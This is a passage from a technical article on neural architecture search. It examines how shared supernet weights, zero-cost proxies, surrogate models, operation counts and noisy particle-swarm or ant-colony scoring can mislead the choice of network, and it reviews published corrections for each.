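| NAO | 92.59 | 93.08 | 19,552 | 3,543 |

The best network from ten ENAS runs had a 7 per cent chance of beating ten random picks when candidates shared weights, compared with 90 per cent when they were trained separately.

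Yu and colleagues compared ENAS, NAO and DARTS with random picks in the standard, much larger search spaces, fully training one architecture per seed. On text, random picks did better on average than DARTS and NAO. On CIFAR-10, the searches averaged between 96.6 and 96.9 per cent, and the random picks averaged 96.4. They conclude that the searches perform similarly to random selection. Their tests show that the advantage of ENAS and NAO on images was unlikely to be chance, but it was at most about 0.4 percentage points. Random picks did well partly because experts had designed the search space so that most networks in it are good.

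### Sampling rare designs more often

A training step on candidate i with learning rate η changes the loss of candidate j by about −η gᵢ·gⱼ, where gᵢ and gⱼ are their gradients on the shared weights. If the gradients point in similar directions, training one also trains the other, so two similar candidates outweigh a third. Javan Roshtkhari, Toews and Pedersoli, in *Debiased One-shot NAS via Density-aware Sampling* (2026), observe that a candidate with many similar neighbours gets much more effective training than an unusual one, even when the supernet samples both equally often. Their method tries to correct this imbalance.

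Their method first trains the supernet briefly with uniform sampling. It then calculates each candidate's average distance d̄ from all the others and samples it with probability proportional to exp(d̄/T), so unusual candidates get more training steps. A very large T gives uniform sampling, while a very small one samples common designs too rarely, which creates the opposite bias. Distances between the networks' outputs worked as well as distances between gradients and took less computation.

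In the example with three candidates, training on C half the time and on A and B a quarter of the time each would move w to zero. The losses for A, B and C would be 1.30, 1.32 and 1.10, so C would come first. Every loss would still be one point too high, but the ranking would be right.

On CIFAR-10, density-aware sampling improved the ranking in three search spaces, though by very different amounts:

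| Search space | τ, uniform | τ, density-aware | Accuracy of top pick, uniform | Accuracy of top pick, density-aware | Best in space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.16 | 0.34 | 90.51 | 91.83 | 92.01 |
| NAS-Bench-Macro | 0.72 | 0.74 | 92.03 | 92.56 | 93.13 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 84.02 | 91.63 | 94.37 |

The improvement of 0.02 on NAS-Bench-Macro could be noise. The improvement on NAS-Bench-201 is substantial and took only 4 per cent more computing time, but about a fifth of all pairs were still in the wrong order. On ImageNet, the accuracy of the network found by a simple search rose from 73.1 to 74.8 per cent.

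In larger spaces, the method can't compare every pair of candidates, so it measures distances from a representative set. On NAS-Bench-201, it worked well with 100 representatives, but with five, the top pick's accuracy fell to 54 per cent. A poor estimate of which designs are unusual can therefore work worse than uniform sampling.

Another correction, FairNAS, gives every operation the same number of updates. In tests by Javan Roshtkhari and colleagues, it raised τ on NAS-Bench-201 from 0.42 to 0.53. Yu and colleagues got negative correlations when they used it on their image-classification spaces, so a correction that works in one space may fail in another.

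### Which repairs remove the cause?

Zela and colleagues tested two repairs of DARTS that leave its final choice by α unchanged. The first stops the search when λ, averaged over a few epochs, has grown by more than a third within five epochs, and returns the architecture from five epochs earlier. The second uses stronger regularisation, here a larger penalty on large weights, while the supernet trains. The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10 in per cent:

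| Operations on each edge | DARTS | Early stopping | Stronger regularisation | Random search with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two preselected operations | 3.84 | 3.01 | 2.78 | 3.23 |
| Convolution or skip | 4.85 | 3.26 | 3.31 | 3.66 |
| Convolution, skip or zero | 3.34 | 2.74 | 2.51 | 2.95 |
| Convolution or noise | 7.20 | 3.71 | 3.56 | 8.07 |

Early stopping ends the search before skip connections take over, but it doesn't remove their advantage, and it means choosing an architecture from a less well-trained supernet.

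Regularisation also limits the symptom, often more effectively. In the full search space, it made no difference on CIFAR-10, where researchers had developed and tuned DARTS, but it lowered the error on CIFAR-100 from 20.6 to 18.0 per cent. However, random search with shared weights did better than DARTS with the larger weight penalty in 4 of the 12 combinations of reduced space and dataset.

The supernet's score was also misleading when Zela and colleagues varied regularisation in a search for networks that estimate depth from pairs of images. They regularised the search by altering the training images more and more strongly. Between moderate and very strong alterations, the supernet's validation error rose from 3.28 to 7.45, while the final network's test error fell from 3.37 to 2.33. Choosing the regularisation strength by the supernet's score would have led to a worse network.

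A common trick is to train only the weights at first, often for half the search, and adjust α afterwards. In *Bag of Tricks for Neural Architecture Search*, Elsken, Staffler and colleagues (2021) say this matters because the search otherwise favours architectures that train faster, especially those with many skip connections. But if Wang and colleagues are right, skip connections keep a large share even when the weights are fully trained, so delaying the changes to α can't remove the whole problem.

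Some searches limit the number of skip connections in a cell. Chu and colleagues drew random architectures with at most two skip connections and got an average accuracy of 97.0 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.8 per cent for their runs of DARTS. The limit can therefore explain a good result even if the search contributes nothing.

Fair DARTS removes the exclusive competition by replacing the softmax with an independent gate between 0 and 1 for each operation. A skip connection can then have a gate close to 1 without pushing the convolution's gate down, and the final network can keep both. An extra term in the loss pushes the gates towards 0 or 1, so rounding them changes the network less. Over seven searches on CIFAR-10, the networks averaged 97.4 per cent accuracy. Adding the extra term to ordinary DARTS made skip connections take over faster and left accuracy at 96.8 per cent, so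 the independent gates seem to be the essential part. Fair DARTS removes one cause of the skip-connection collapse, but all its operations still train together in one supernet, and a large gate does not directly prove that an operation is useful.

Wang and colleagues replace the measure with the drop in the supernet's validation accuracy when an operation is removed. Their method visits the edges in random order, removes each operation on an edge in turn, and keeps the one whose removal causes the largest drop. It then trains the remaining supernet for five epochs to recover before moving to the next edge. With the same search and final training, this lowered the average test error of DARTS on CIFAR-10 from 3.00 to 2.61 per cent. Two DARTS variants that already had better safeguards improved by only 0.13 and 0.10 percentage points.

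Removing operations corrects the mistake of treating α as a measure of worth, but the accuracies still come from the supernet, so errors in the shared weights remain. An operation that has adapted to the others in the mixture may cause a large drop in accuracy when removed, yet be a poor choice for a network that trains without them.

Only training each candidate separately removes the effect of shared weights from its score. Liu and colleagues do this in a limited way. They run DARTS four times, train each resulting cell from scratch for 100 epochs and keep the one that does best on validation data. Elsken and colleagues recommend collecting a set of candidates in this way and comparing them under conditions closer to the final ones.

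Training the finalists separately can't help if they are all bad. Zela and colleagues used the same four-run selection for the results in the table, and standard DARTS still had errors of 4.85 per cent in the space with skip connections and 7.20 per cent in the one with noise. The finalists need to come from searches with different biases, such as different regularisation strengths, so that at least some avoid the collapse.

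## What goes wrong when a formula or a predictor replaces training?

A supernet needs trained shared weights before it can score candidates. Zero-cost proxies instead apply a formula to a candidate's random initial weights, and surrogates predict its score from a description of its architecture. Neither method trains the candidate, alone or within a supernet. Scoring a candidate usually takes seconds or less, so a search can score far more candidates than it could train. This also gives the search far more chances to find a candidate that the formula or surrogate overrates.

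### The activation-overlap score

Mellor, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Architecture Search without Training*, score a network by how differently it responds to different images before training. Their formula applies to networks of rectified linear units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative values into zero. For each image in a small batch, every unit is either active or inactive, which gives a code of ones and zeros. If two images have nearly the same code, the network applies nearly the same linear function to both, and training should have trouble telling them apart. The score compares all pairs of codes in a matrix K and takes the logarithm of its determinant:

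Kᵢⱼ = N − d(cᵢ, cⱼ), score = ln det K

Here N is the number of units and d(cᵢ, cⱼ) is the number of places where the codes of images i and j differ. With 100 units and two images whose codes differ in 50 places, the determinant is 100² − 50² = 7,500 and the score is 8.9. If the codes differ in only 10 places, the score is 7.5.

The score also rises with the number of units. With 200 units and codes that differ in 100 places, the images are no more different than before in relative terms, but the score goes from 8.9 to 10.3. For a batch of B images,

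score = B ln N + ln det R

where R contains the share of units that agree for each pair of images. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DAS*, similarly split the score into the power to distinguish inputs and the number of units. With 128 images, doubling the number of units adds 89 to the score. Lowering the agreement between every pair of images from 75 to 50 per cent adds 88. A search can therefore gain as much from a bigger network as from one that separates images much better.

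Mellor and colleagues tested the score on NAS-Bench-201, where the accuracy of every architecture is known. On CIFAR-100, a random architecture averaged 60.8 per cent. The highest-scoring of 10 random architectures averaged 68.6 per cent, 1.1 points below the best of the 10. The highest-scoring of 100 averaged 69.5 per cent, but this was 2.1 points below the best. The gap also widened on the other two datasets. Choosing by score worked well for avoiding bad networks and less well for choosing between good ones, which matters more as the search gets larger. Still, scoring 100 candidates took 30 seconds, and an evolutionary search that used 12,000 seconds of training reached only 71.8 per cent.

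Replacing the images with random noise had little effect on the scores' general trend, so the scores seem to measure something about the architecture and very little about the task.

### SynFlow and the number of paths

SynFlow ignores the data completely. Researchers first used it to decide which weights to delete from an untrained network. It replaces every weight w with its absolute value, sets all inputs to 1 and adds up the outputs to get a total, R. The score is

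S = Σ |w| · ∂R/∂|w|

where the sum runs over all the weights. Each term measures how much of R flows through that weight. In a plain chain of layers, R is a sum over all paths from input to output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Since every path crosses every layer once, each layer's weights contribute R to the sum, and a chain of L layers scores S = L · R.

In a chain of 10 equally wide layers, doubling the width doubles the choice of unit at 11 points along each path, including the input and the output, so there are 2¹¹ times as many paths. Standard random initialisation compensates for the extra inputs by making each weight smaller by a factor of √2, which divides the product of the weights along each path by 2⁵. The score still rises 64-fold, so a search that maximises it would keep widening the network until it reached the edge of the search space or a limit on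 size.

*A Deeper Look at Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) describes SynFlow as something of a soft parameter counter. It cites a proof by Xuefei Ning and colleagues that SynFlow's value increases with the number of parameters (weights) in the network.

### Do proxies beat a parameter count?

If a proxy mainly measures size, designers could simply count parameters. Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022), in *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, computed 13 proxies, including such simple counts, on 28 tasks and measured what else the scores correlated with. The table gives correlations with the number of parameters in two search spaces, NAS-Bench-101 and the much larger DARTS space:

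| Correlated with parameter count | NAS-Bench-101 | DARTS space |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Activation-overlap score | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| SynFlow | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Larger networks in NAS-Bench-101 were hardly more accurate, but the overlap score strongly favoured them. The figures for SynFlow may understate its bias towards size, because they measure how well a straight line fits and SynFlow's scores grow multiplicatively. Most proxies also gave lower scores to networks with many skip connections, although the number of skip connections had little to do with accuracy.

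The post on the ICLR Blog Track compared six proxies with two simple counts, parameters and arithmetic operations, on 12 tasks. The operation count had the best average rank, though all eight were close. For the same 1,000 architectures, SynFlow's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.79 on CIFAR-100, 0.18 on the same images projected onto a sphere, and zero on an artificial dataset. A formula that ignores the data ranks the architectures in the same order for every dataset, so it can't be right for all of them. On the artificial dataset, most of the proxies had negative correlations, so selecting by them was worse than picking at random. *Zero-Cost Operation Scoring in Differentiable Architecture Search* (Xiang, Dudziak and colleagues, 2022) also reports that proxies degrade significantly in larger search spaces.

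Newer proxies rank architectures better. Lee and Ham (2024), in *AZ-NAS*, responded to the weak correlations of earlier methods by combining several proxies. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA-NAS*, re-ran most of the existing proxies under one protocol and compared their rank correlations with accuracy in four search spaces:

| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | Networks that differ only in width |
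|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| SynFlow | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Activation overlap | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| ZiCo | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that no single proxy robustly beats a parameter count across spaces. In their own table, however, ZiCo, a proxy based on gradients, beats the parameter count in all four columns, though by only 0.02 in the last. The table lists 0.89 for MeCo, another recent proxy, in the width space, but according to a footnote this is an absolute value. The real correlation is negative, so a search that maximised MeCo there would favour the worst networks.

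Proxies that ranked architectures better also didn't reliably pick better ones. Yang and colleagues drew 3,000 architectures from NAS-Bench-201 and recorded the accuracy of each proxy's top choice, over five runs. ZiCo, GradSign and SWAP got exactly the same average accuracies as the parameter count on all three datasets, so all four almost certainly chose the same networks. AZ-NAS, which had a much higher rank correlation, did better than the parameter count on one dataset and worse on two.

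Researchers have also started to automate the design of proxy combinations. *Bi-EZP* (2026) uses a language model to guide the evolution of programs that combine proxies. This second search could overfit to the benchmarks used to measure its fitness.

### Why a search finds a surrogate's mistakes

A surrogate can learn from real accuracies which features matter, so it doesn't have to rely on size. But it is trained on only a sample of the search space, so its errors tend to be small for architectures similar to those in the sample and large for unfamiliar ones. The highest prediction is often for an unfamiliar architecture, where the errors are largest.

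Suppose a surrogate scores 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar candidates. The accuracies and error sizes are invented, and the errors are unbiased and normally distributed:

| Candidates | True accuracy of each | Standard deviation of the surrogate's error | Expected highest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 94.0 | 0.1 | 94.3 |
| Unfamiliar | 92.0 | 1.0 | 95.2 |

The search will usually return an unfamiliar candidate that is two points worse than any familiar one. This is the winner's curse again, but re-scoring the candidate with the same surrogate can't reveal it, because the surrogate gives the same prediction every time.

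Bayesian optimisation often prefers uncertain candidates. This is reasonable when the search trains each candidate it chooses, because the result corrects the surrogate, but it is dangerous when the search returns the candidate with the highest prediction without training it.

### Stress tests of NAS-Bench-301

The DARTS search space has more than 10¹⁸ architectures, far too many to train. Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, trained about 60,000 of them on CIFAR-10 and fitted surrogate models to the results. The resulting benchmark, NAS-Bench-301, lets researchers test a search algorithm in seconds, while a real run can take over a hundred GPU days. But an algorithm that exploits errors in the surrogate would look better than it is.

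Surrogates also average out noise across similar architectures, which gives them an advantage over a single training run. On NAS-Bench-101, Zela and colleagues fitted a surrogate to one run per architecture and used it to predict the average of two further runs. Its mean error was 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.45 when the first run itself was used as the prediction.

They then tested the kind of cell that standard DARTS tends to collapse into, full of skip connections and pooling. They took cells from the surrogates' test set and replaced a growing share of the operations with one of these types. The two main surrogates, a graph neural network and a boosted-tree model called XGBoost, both correctly predicted that accuracy would fall. XGBoost also predicted the slight benefit of a few skip connections.

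A harder test fitted the surrogates to all the architectures except those found by one search algorithm. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The rank correlation is a form of Kendall's τ that ignores tiny differences.

| Search left out | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS | −0.15 to 0.12 | 0.77 to 0.78 |
| BANANAS | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.57 to 0.60 |

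Without data from DARTS, the surrogates greatly overrated cells with many skip connections but still ranked them below most others, so a search on this benchmark would probably avoid them. BANANAS, which uses Bayesian optimisation, mostly finds good architectures. The surrogates predicted the accuracy of these architectures well but had more trouble ranking them. Ranking errors are more serious than errors in predicted accuracy when choosing the best architecture. The surrogates were also slightly too optimistic about the best architectures.

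These tests cover a failure that researchers already knew about. Replacing operations at random is also a much weaker test than searching millions of candidates for the highest prediction. Zela and colleagues acknowledge that people may design algorithms that overfit the benchmark. They recommend that searches use only the surrogate's predictions, not its gradients, and that researchers avoid testing a search on a surrogate of the same type as the one it uses internally. *OptiProxy-NAS* (2025) still used the XGBoost version for its experiments, to match the methods it was compared with. Results from a common surrogate are comparable, but they also share its errors.

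Yang and colleagues ran a small check against real training. They took the one architecture that each of four methods selected from the DARTS space and trained it with five seeds. Their CoRA-Rank method combines five proxies, and CoRA-Refine adds information from short training runs.

| Selected by | Accuracy predicted by NAS-Bench-301 | Test error after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 93.03 | 3.09 |
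| AZ-NAS | 93.61 | 3.11 |
| CoRA-Rank | 94.29 | 3.04 |
| CoRA-Refine | 94.55 | 2.81 |

The surrogate predicted that CoRA-Rank's choice would beat the random one by 1.26 points, but the actual difference was 0.05 points, well within the noise. Surrogate error could explain this, but the benchmark predicts accuracy after 100 epochs and these networks trained for 600, so the longer training may have narrowed the gap. With one architecture per method, the result could also be partly chance.

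### Operation counts and real speed

Architecture searches for phones and other small devices often reward speed as well as accuracy, and many estimate speed by counting a network's multiplications and additions. The count is exact, so the estimate has no noise. But designers want low latency, meaning that the network takes little time to run on the device, and the count leaves out the time a chip spends moving data to and from memory.

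Take a device that can perform 100 billion multiply-adds and move 10 gigabytes of data per second. If it does both at once, the slower of the two determines the latency:

| Network | Multiply-adds | Data moved | Time to compute | Time to move data | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 million | 40 megabytes | 6 ms | 4 ms | 6 ms |
| B | 400 million | 90 megabytes | 4 ms | 9 ms | 9 ms |

A search that counts operations selects B, although B is 50 per cent slower. Skip connections and pooling are an extreme case, since they need few or no multiplications but still read and write data. They can therefore be a shortcut in a search for fast networks, as skip connections are in DARTS.

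Mingxing Tan and colleagues gave a real example in 2018, when they presented the search method MnasNet. The image classifiers MobileNet and NASNet needed almost the same number of multiply-adds (575 and 564 million) but took 113 and 183 milliseconds to run on a phone.

Zela and colleagues also built a surrogate that predicts how long an architecture takes to train and evaluate. It reached an R² of 0.987, higher than any of their accuracy models. They had run some of the evaluations on different processors, so they used only the measurements from one type of hardware. A model like this needs new measurements for every device.

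Latency is much easier to check than accuracy because training the weights hardly changes it. Designers can run every finalist on the actual device for a few seconds before training any of them.

### Correcting proxies and surrogates

The simplest correction for a biased proxy is to divide its score by the property it favours. Krishnakumar and colleagues used

f′(a) = f(a) / (b(a) + C)

where f is the proxy, b is the property, such as the number of operations in a cell, and C controls the strength of the correction. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-100, reducing SynFlow's preference for large cells raised its correlation with accuracy from 0.68 to 0.71. But removing the overlap score's preference for convolutions in the DARTS space lowered its correlation from 0.49 to 0.03. Nearly all of the score's predictive power there came from the bias. Finding the right C also requires the accuracies of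 some trained networks.

Those accuracies may be more useful for fitting a surrogate that takes the proxies as inputs, because the surrogate can learn how much weight to give each proxy on the task. Krishnakumar and colleagues fitted boosted trees to 100 trained architectures from NAS-Bench-201 and predicted the ranking of 1,000 others on CIFAR-100. Adding the 13 proxies to each architecture's description raised the rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.91. Proxies work unusually well on this benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

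Combining proxies without using any measured accuracies is less reliable, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that most of them share, and weak proxies dilute strong ones. CoRA-Rank had the highest correlation of all the untrained scores on NAS-Bench-201, but on networks that differ in width its correlation was only 0.75, lower than the 0.82 for parameter count.

For surrogates, a common safeguard is to train several models and subtract a multiple of their disagreement from the average prediction. In the invented example, subtracting two standard deviations lowers the best familiar candidate to 94.1 and the best unfamiliar one to 93.2, so a familiar candidate wins. This works only if the models disagree where they are wrong, and models fitted to similar data can make the same mistake. Zela and colleagues built ensembles of ten models each, whose predictions varied by an average of only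 0.03 to 0.06 percentage points, while retraining the same architectures with new seeds gave a standard deviation of about 0.16 points.

Retraining the surrogate on the candidates with the highest predicted accuracy corrects such mistakes. The search trains these candidates, adds their real accuracies to the data, refits the surrogate and repeats. In the example, training the first unfamiliar winner would give an accuracy of 92 instead of the predicted 95.2, and the refitted surrogate would also lower its predictions for similar candidates. Zela and colleagues found that surrogates fitted partly to architectures from real searches consistently predicted new ones better than surrogates fitted to the same number of random architectures. The data should still include some bad networks. When Zela and colleagues fitted surrogates only to architectures with over 92 per cent accuracy, the surrogates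 overestimated the accuracy of worse ones, and the graph network's rank correlation among these was only 0.29.

Even with these corrections, a search still needs to train its top candidates. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, on networks that differ in width, CoRA-Refine ranked the whole space well, but the network it ranked first reached only 67.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 because the method had relied too much on one misleading early learning curve. Using the proxies to shortlist networks and then training each of those for 14 epochs found one that reached 70.2 per cent. The short runs took about 1 per cent of the computation needed to train all 3,000 candidates fully.

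Proxies can also save computation earlier in a search that still trains its candidates. *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (Abdelfattah et al., 2021) used them to help conventional searches and matched the best previous result on NAS-Bench-101 four times as fast.

Skipping training during the search saves less time than it appears to, because the chosen network still has to be trained. In the ICLR Blog Track post's example from the DARTS space, a proxy cuts the search from 0.3 GPU days to 0.05. Training the final network takes another 1.2 GPU days, so the whole process becomes only 1.2 times as fast.

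## Are swarm methods more prone to false scores than other searches?

A particle swarm relies more heavily on old scores than most searches do. It stores the best position that each particle has visited, together with the score from that visit, and these positions steer the particles from then on. If one of the scores was lucky, the swarm can keep moving towards a mediocre design. (Groups of language-model agents are sometimes called swarms too, but they work differently.)

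### How a particle represents an architecture

Each particle has a position x, which encodes one candidate, and a velocity v. At every step, the search updates each coordinate by

v ← wv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

x ← x + v

Here p is the particle's personal best, the best position it has visited, and g is the global best, the best position any particle has visited. The constant w controls how much of the old velocity carries over, c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the pulls toward p and g, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1.

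Suppose one coordinate is the number of filters in a layer. A particle is at 40 with a velocity of 4, and its personal best is 50 and the global best is 90. With w = 0.7, c₁ = c₂ = 1.5 and both random numbers at 0.5, the new velocity is 2.8 + 7.5 + 37.5 = 47.8. The particle moves to 87.8, which the search rounds to 88 filters.

Rounding makes less sense for choices without a natural order. If 0 stands for a convolution, 1 for pooling and 2 for a skip connection, a particle halfway between a high-scoring convolution and a high-scoring skip connection is rounded to pooling, although neither score was evidence for pooling. Real encodings often mix numbers and categories. In *Resource-Efficient Automatic Software Vulnerability Assessment via Knowledge Distillation and Particle Swarm Optimization* (2025), a particle has 13 entries, including a learning rate and the name of a method for splitting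 text into tokens.

The update rule also subtracts one position from another, so all positions need the same length. *A Particle Swarm Optimization-based Flexible Convolutional Auto-Encoder for Image Classification* (2017) points out that this is a problem when nobody knows the best number of layers in advance. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Deep Convolutional Neural Networks by Variable-length Particle Swarm Optimization*, solved it with a "disabled" layer type, which the search removes when it decodes the position.

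IPPSO designs image classifiers with up to nine layers and encodes each layer as two whole numbers. The first mainly sets the layer's type: 0 to 15 is a convolution, 16 to 23 pooling, 24 to 31 a fully connected layer and 32 to 39 a disabled one. Equally small moves can have very different effects. For the convolution (2, 61), adding one to the second number changes the stride, the step by which the filters move across the image, from 2 to 3, while adding one to the first gives the layer 64 more filters.

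IPPSO computes fitness by training each candidate for 10 epochs on one part of the training data and measuring its accuracy on the rest. It evaluates each position once, using a swarm of 30 particles.

### Ant colony search

In ant colony search, each "ant" builds a candidate by taking a partly random walk through a graph of possible layers. Ants are more likely to take connections with higher weights, called pheromone, and the search adds pheromone along the paths that produced good candidates.

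*DeepSwarm* (Byla and Pang, 2019) used this method to design image classifiers. At each layer, an ant takes the most attractive option with a probability called greediness, and otherwise picks an option at random, with probability proportional to its attractiveness. When all the ants have finished, the best one strengthens its path by an amount that depends on its classifier's accuracy. The search then allows one more layer and sends out new ants.

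DeepSwarm scores each ant by the accuracy of its trained network, with a tenth of the training images held out for validation. To save time, a new network reuses the best weights from the longest path it shares with an earlier one. This may create a bias like a supernet's, because a candidate on a popular path starts with better-trained weights than an equally good candidate elsewhere.

Greedier ants found networks whose scores held up less well after further training. Over five trials on CIFAR-10, ants with a greediness of 0.75 found networks with an average error of 16.80 per cent, compared with 18.12 per cent for a greediness of 0.25. After 50 more epochs of training, the greedier ants' networks had the higher error, at 13.72 per cent compared with 12.89 per cent. Byla and Pang suggest that less greedy ants find deeper networks, which generalise better. Reused weights or short training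 could also explain the reversal, and five trials are few for a difference of this size.

### One lucky score, stored for the whole search

Suppose the noise in one evaluation has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and a candidate with a true accuracy of 94.2 per cent scores 94.9. A score that high is rare for any one such candidate, but among 600 evaluations of equally good candidates, about six would reach or exceed it. The swarm stores 94.9 as its global best score and pulls every particle towards that candidate's position.

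Later, a particle reaches a better candidate, with a true accuracy of 94.5. To replace the global best it has to score above 94.9, which takes luck of 1.33 standard deviations and happens only about 9 per cent of the time. In the other 91 per cent, the swarm keeps the worse candidate as its guide. If the search scored the stored candidate again, the odds would improve quickly:

| What the search stores for the lucky candidate | Expected stored score | Chance that the better candidate beats it |
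|---|---|---|
| The original score | 94.90 | 9% |
| The average of the original and one new score | 94.55 | 44% |
| The average of the original and four new scores | 94.34 | 69% |
| One new score only | 94.20 | 76% |

The personal bests are inflated too. If 30 particles each score 20 equally good candidates, the personal bests are on average 0.56 points too high, and the global best is about 0.9 points too high. Particles therefore reject many real improvements on their personal bests, regardless of the global best.

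Rounding can add to the problem because, as the swarm contracts, many nearby positions decode to the same architecture. If the search retrains that architecture each time and keeps the highest score, repetition increases the inflation. With 30 runs of one architecture, the highest score is on average 0.6 points too high. A search can avoid this by recognising repeated architectures and averaging each one's scores.

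IPPSO never rescores a stored best. In the one run that Wang and colleagues plot, the global best appeared within a few generations and no later candidate beat it. They take this as a sign that the swarm had reached the optimum, but a lucky early score would produce the same plot. Luck matters most when the best candidates are nearly equal, and their map of the search space has many peaks of similar height. Rescoring the stored best a few times would have shown which explanation was right.

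The effect of a lucky score can fade more easily in an ant colony search. In DeepSwarm, each ant that uses a connection moves that connection's pheromone back towards the starting level. If each ant removes a tenth of the excess, 35 per cent of it is left after ten ants. But the effect doesn't fade if the search keeps strengthening the path with the highest score so far. DeepSwarm's formula does this, while its pseudocode strengthens the path of the best ant in the current generation.

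### Particle swarms under noise

Research on noisy particle swarms mostly uses mathematical test functions, whose true values are known. In *Particle Swarm Optimization and Sequential Sampling in Noisy Environments* (2005), Bartz-Beielstein, Blum and Branke minimised a sum of ten squares with random noise added to each evaluation. They observed that overrated positions form a barrier around the optimum, so the swarm stops improving at some distance from it.

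One experiment compared two swarms to find out which stored scores do the most harm. The first was given the correct answer whenever a particle compared a new position with its personal best, and it kept improving throughout the search. The second was always given the correct choice of the best personal best, but its particles still updated their personal bests from noisy scores, and it stagnated. Errors in the personal bests therefore seem more harmful than errors in choosing among them. The comparison favours the first swarm, though, because it received one correct answer per particle at every step, while the second received only one per step for the whole swarm.

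They also tested two practical remedies. One evaluates every position several times and uses the average. The other, optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA), gives most of the extra evaluations to positions that are hard to tell apart from the leader. If two positions trail the leader by δ₁ and δ₂ and their scores have noise σ₁ and σ₂, their numbers of evaluations should have the ratio

N₁ / N₂ = (σ₁/δ₁)² / (σ₂/δ₂)²

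With equal noise, a position 0.1 points behind the leader gets 16 times as many evaluations as one 0.4 points behind. The table gives the final error after 10,000 evaluations in total, with noise of 10. A perfect result is zero:

| Evaluation method | Default swarm settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Once per position | 9.08 | 6.94 |
| A fixed number of repeats | 7.59 | 4.99 |
| OCBA | 6.81 | 1.98 |

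Repeated evaluation helped even though it left fewer evaluations for new positions. Tuning the settings, including the strength of the pulls, was not enough on its own. *Analysis of Fitness Noise in Particle Swarm Optimization* similarly reports that neither a larger swarm nor more iterations is an efficient remedy for the large noise common in robot learning.

A remedy can improve the reported score without improving the result. In *Distributed Particle Swarm Optimization using Optimal Computing Budget Allocation for Multi-Robot Learning*, Di Mario, Navarro and Martinoli used swarms to set the 24 weights of a small neural network that steers simulated robots around obstacles. They measured the true performance of each best solution with 100 further evaluations. When a swarm re-evaluated its personal bests and averaged the scores, the reported performance was still much higher than the true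 performance. A bad new solution could replace a consistently good old one after a single lucky score.

Errors in reported scores were about ten times smaller for swarms with OCBA. But the version that shared information only between neighbouring particles did not find significantly better solutions, statistically, than the swarm with simple re-evaluation. A version with access to all the scores did slightly better.

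Making particles forget their old scores is less effective. Rada-Vilela (2021), in *Population Statistics for Particle Swarm Optimization on Problems Subject to Noise*, compared many remedies on 20 large test functions. Evaporation, which gradually lowers stored scores so that newer ones can replace them, gave the worst results of the methods that evaluate each position once, because particles too often moved in the wrong direction. Plain repeated evaluation was the worst of the methods that use extra evaluations, and methods that combined the two approaches were the best overall.

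### Comparisons with other searches

Other searches also store lucky scores. A simple hill climber compares each new candidate with the best so far, and *Optimal resampling for the noisy OneMax problem* (2016) shows that the hill climber benefits from averaging the best candidate's scores. Karpathy's autoresearch has the same weakness, as does any evolutionary search that keeps its best members indefinitely. Ageing evolution avoids this during the search by removing old members.

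Pugh, Martinoli and Zhang (2005), in *Particle Swarm Optimization for Unsupervised Robotic Learning*, ran a particle swarm and a genetic algorithm, a standard type of evolutionary search, on the same noisy functions. They also tested a version of each that scores its stored candidates again at every step and keeps the worst score. These versions ran for half as many steps, to compensate for the extra evaluations. The table gives average errors over 20 runs:

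| Function | Noise | Genetic algorithm | With re-evaluation | Particle swarm | With re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 0 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Sphere | 20 | 115 | 69.5 | 19.1 | 14.6 |
| Rosenbrock | 0 | 34.6 | 33.1 | 7.4 | 13.3 |
| Rosenbrock | 20 | 133 | 49.8 | 134 | 47.2 |
| Rastrigin | 0 | 157 | 154 | 48.3 | 78.0 |
| Rastrigin | 20 | 213 | 182 | 108 | 76.1 |

On the sphere function, noise harmed the genetic algorithm far more than the swarm. On Rosenbrock, the swarm lost its lead. On Rastrigin, it kept its lead, though re-evaluation worsened its results at lower noise levels. Both methods failed on a fourth function once the noise was more than slight. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues also compared a tuned swarm with a simple evolution strategy that keeps one parent and one child. The evolution strategy improved faster at first but stopped further from the optimum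 than the swarm.

These results do not suggest that noise misleads swarms more than evolutionary searches in general. However, Pugh and colleagues' genetic algorithm kept the best half of the pooled parents and children, so it also kept lucky scores. A comparison with ageing evolution might be less favourable to the swarm.

### Optimisers that head for the centre

Some swarm methods also have a misleadingly good reputation because researchers often test new optimisers on mathematical functions whose best point is at zero, in the centre of the search space. An optimiser that pulls candidates towards the centre does very well on these functions without searching. The candidates' scores are exact, but they overstate how good the optimiser is.

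A simple example is an operator that halves every coordinate. If the function is a sum of 30 squares with its minimum at zero, 40 halvings reduce a starting value of 100 in each coordinate to less than a billionth, so the error is practically zero. If the minimum is 20 units from zero in every coordinate, the same operator ends at an error of 30 × 20², or 12,000.

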